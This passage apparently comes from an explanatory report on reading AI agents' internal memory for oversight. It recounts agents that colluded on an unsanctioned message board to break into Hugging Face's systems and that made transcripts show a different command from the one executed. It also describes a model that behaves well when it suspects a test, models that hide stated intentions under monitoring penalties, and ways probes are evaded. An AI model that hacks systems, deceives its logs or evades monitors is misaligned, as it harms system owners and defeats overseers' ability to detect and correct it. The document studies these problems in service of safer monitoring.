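However, a low depth doesn't make a memory readable. An ordinary transformer gets the same score whether or not its cache holds a goal it never mentions. The score reflects how much hidden thinking a design permits, so finding out what the memory holds still requires the methods in earlier sections.

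### Did investigators read the agents' memories?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Most of the transcripts seemed to be missing a little of the agent's activity.

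The published reports show no sign that anyone read the agents' internals. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Reading the agents' internals might have added little in this case. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing and often acknowledged that it was out of bounds. Henry quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI therefore plans more of this monitoring, along with better security and changes to training, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR's main difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts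 ran to millions of tokens, and the AI agents that helped to analyse them made mistakes. Activations would have given METR far more data to analyse.

Memory readings could have been useful for checking the transcripts themselves. Some agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases it found were small tests, but better-hidden ones could have escaped notice. If an agent used this trick without writing about it, the transcript would look normal, but the agent would need some internal record that the transcript was false in order to exploit the trick. Nobody has tested whether a probe could find that record.

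### Saving a memory for later

A developer could prepare for such an investigation by saving snapshots of agents' memories, but saving the whole KV cache takes a lot of space. The cache of the 380-million-parameter transformer described earlier would take up 12.6 gigabytes for a million tokens, and the caches for 1,300 transcripts of that length would fill about 16 terabytes. Large models usually need much more.

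To rebuild a transformer's cache later, a developer only needs to keep the exact model and the exact text it received at each step, including any summaries that replaced older text. Rerunning the model on that text reproduces the cache, apart from small rounding differences. If the number of loops can vary, the developer also needs to record it. A rerun can also rebuild a hidden state, but saving the state directly is often practical because its size is fixed. Memory vectors from earlier sessions need to be saved unless the developer has kept everything that went into them.

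Memory reading can help investigators only if they can run the model. According to The Decoder, a news site, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts and search the training data. The same access would let them read activations.

Memory reading would mainly help overseers tell mistakes from intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, because it may have acted for harmless reasons. For example, a memory snapshot might show whether the instruction to keep a file was still active when an agent deleted it. The closest evidence from a production model is the rigged-calculator case, in which natural language autoencoders suggested why Claude Opus 4.6 had reported a different number from the one its tool returned.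 They read individual activations during a short task, and no published work has reconstructed an incident from the memory of a deployed agent.

### Comparing goals, checking summaries and resetting agents

A monitor could also read the agent's memory during a task, decode its current goal, and raise an alarm when that goal differs from the assigned one. The evidence for this comes from small experiments, such as the one in which a probe identified a grid-world transformer's subgoals about half the time. With a language model, the probe would have to find the goal at the point where the agent chooses an action, and the goal-drift studies have not tested this.

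Memory reading could also check what an agent retains when software replaces its history with a summary. A person can see whether the summary mentions an instruction, but not whether the instruction still influences the agent as it did before. A researcher could run the agent from the same point with the full history and with the summary, then compare its decoded goal and next actions. The evidence so far is behavioural, such as the lower scores of agents that lost access to their compressed history.

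The strongest evidence for editing a memory comes from toy agents, especially the Sokoban networks. Henry also describes a case from a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, and in over 80% its output included a suspicion that the scenario was a test. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed directions in its activations associated with that suspicion. Most of these edits led to misbehaviour in 0% to 5% of cases, and the highest rate was 8% or 9%. Suppressing random directions had no such effect. The edits revealed behaviour that the ordinary test had missed, but they changed the activations during a test rather than a memory built up over a long task.

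Fully resetting an agent's memory is easier than editing it, but the agent may have stored information elsewhere. The Hugging Face agents worked in containers, isolated software environments that sometimes reset. METR notes that a reset could return an agent's memory to an earlier state while leaving its messages on the board. The agent could then have read them and resumed its earlier work. Resets also removed parts of some transcripts, so a developer should save the memory and transcript before resetting a suspicious agent.

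### False alarms add up

A monitor that reads memory at every step has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a task of 2,000 steps is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. To keep false alarms to 1% of tasks, the error rate would have to be about one in 200,000 steps. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 600,000 harmless steps without a single false alarm.

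Errors in reading a memory are unlikely to be independent, because a misleading pattern may stay in the memory for many steps. If the errors came in runs of 20 steps, the same 0.1% false-alarm rate would affect only about 10% of tasks. A developer should therefore measure false alarms per task as well as per step.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high if misbehaviour is rare. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times. Suppose all 34 flags were genuine, and a memory monitor caught every case but also raised a false alarm in 1% of the tasks. Reviewers would then have to check 542 false alarms alongside the 34 real cases.

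Such a monitor could still be useful as a first filter. Korbak and colleagues point out that many false alarms are acceptable when having the model try again takes few resources. If a second check cleared 99% of false alarms independently of the first, the share of harmless tasks that ended in an alarm in the original example would fall from 86% to about 2%.

A memory monitor that misses many cases may also be worth adding if it catches some that a text monitor misses. If the text monitor missed 20% of cases, the memory monitor missed 50%, and their failures were independent, together they would miss only 10%. Real failures probably overlap more than this. For instance, models that write little because they have automated a behaviour may also be harder to read with methods such as the J-lens.

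### When a probe stops working

The rates above apply only to situations like those in the monitor's tests. Henry cites a 2021 finding that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to encode a single concept on one dataset but not on another. A long task can create this problem even without a change of dataset, because after thousands of steps an agent may reach states absent from the probe's training data. Researchers should therefore test a probe on new kinds of task and on late steps, as well as on new episodes of a familiar task.

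Retraining the agent can also break a probe. Even if the new version behaves the same way, it may store a fact along a different direction or in a different layer. The old probe might then miss the fact even though the agent still uses it. Developers would need to retest the probe after each update and measure its false-alarm rate again.

Training can also unintentionally make a memory harder to read. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers penalised models for stating an intention to misbehave in their chain of thought. Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models stopped stating their intention. A penalty based on a memory probe could have a similar effect, because training would reward any change that lowers the probe's output, even if the content remains. Henry notes that other researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although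 they needed access to the probe or control over training. It would be safer to keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking.

### Designing a memory that people can read

Given these weaknesses, some researchers would rather keep agents' reasoning and memory in text from the start. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what it would take to argue that a system is safe because its chain of thought is monitored. Advanced models would have to keep a readable chain of thought, or developers would need another model to translate the models' internal reasoning into text.

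Redwood Research doubts that translation is a full substitute, because text trained to rebuild activations, as in a natural language autoencoder, can become a code for them. Its depth measure therefore doesn't count such text as readable. Redwood Research wants developers to disclose this measure, which they can calculate before training begins. Korbak and colleagues similarly recommend that developers document any decision to deploy a model without a readable chain of thought. Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

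The main objection to a firm rule is that it could give up savings in computing power. Kahn reports that looped transformers have matched standard ones in some studies with 50% to 90% less computing power. Developers can also add loops to existing models. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), doing so improved the performance of three models of about a billion parameters on reasoning tasks. The savings for large models are less certain, since the analysis of Astra's design mentions a long-standing finding that extra parameters work better than extra loops for the same amount of compute. A firm rule could also reduce safety. Korbak and colleagues consider it plausible that directly training a model's reasoning could make the model better aligned, even if the reasoning then became a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

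As a compromise, developers could let an agent keep details in unreadable memory but require it to carry goals, permissions and commitments forward as text. They could enforce this by regularly erasing its internal memory and restarting the agent from its written notes. If the agent carries on equally well, the notes contain what it needs, though someone would still have to check that they mean what they appear to mean.

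Restarting an agent from written notes would hurt its performance more on some tasks than on others. The memory system of Wang, Yao and colleagues scored almost as well with summaries of older history as with the full text, so agents doing office and coding work may lose little. But that system kept recent history in full, which makes it a milder test than a complete restart. An agent like the blind navigators, whose memory holds the layout of a house, would probably lose much more if it restarted from a written description.
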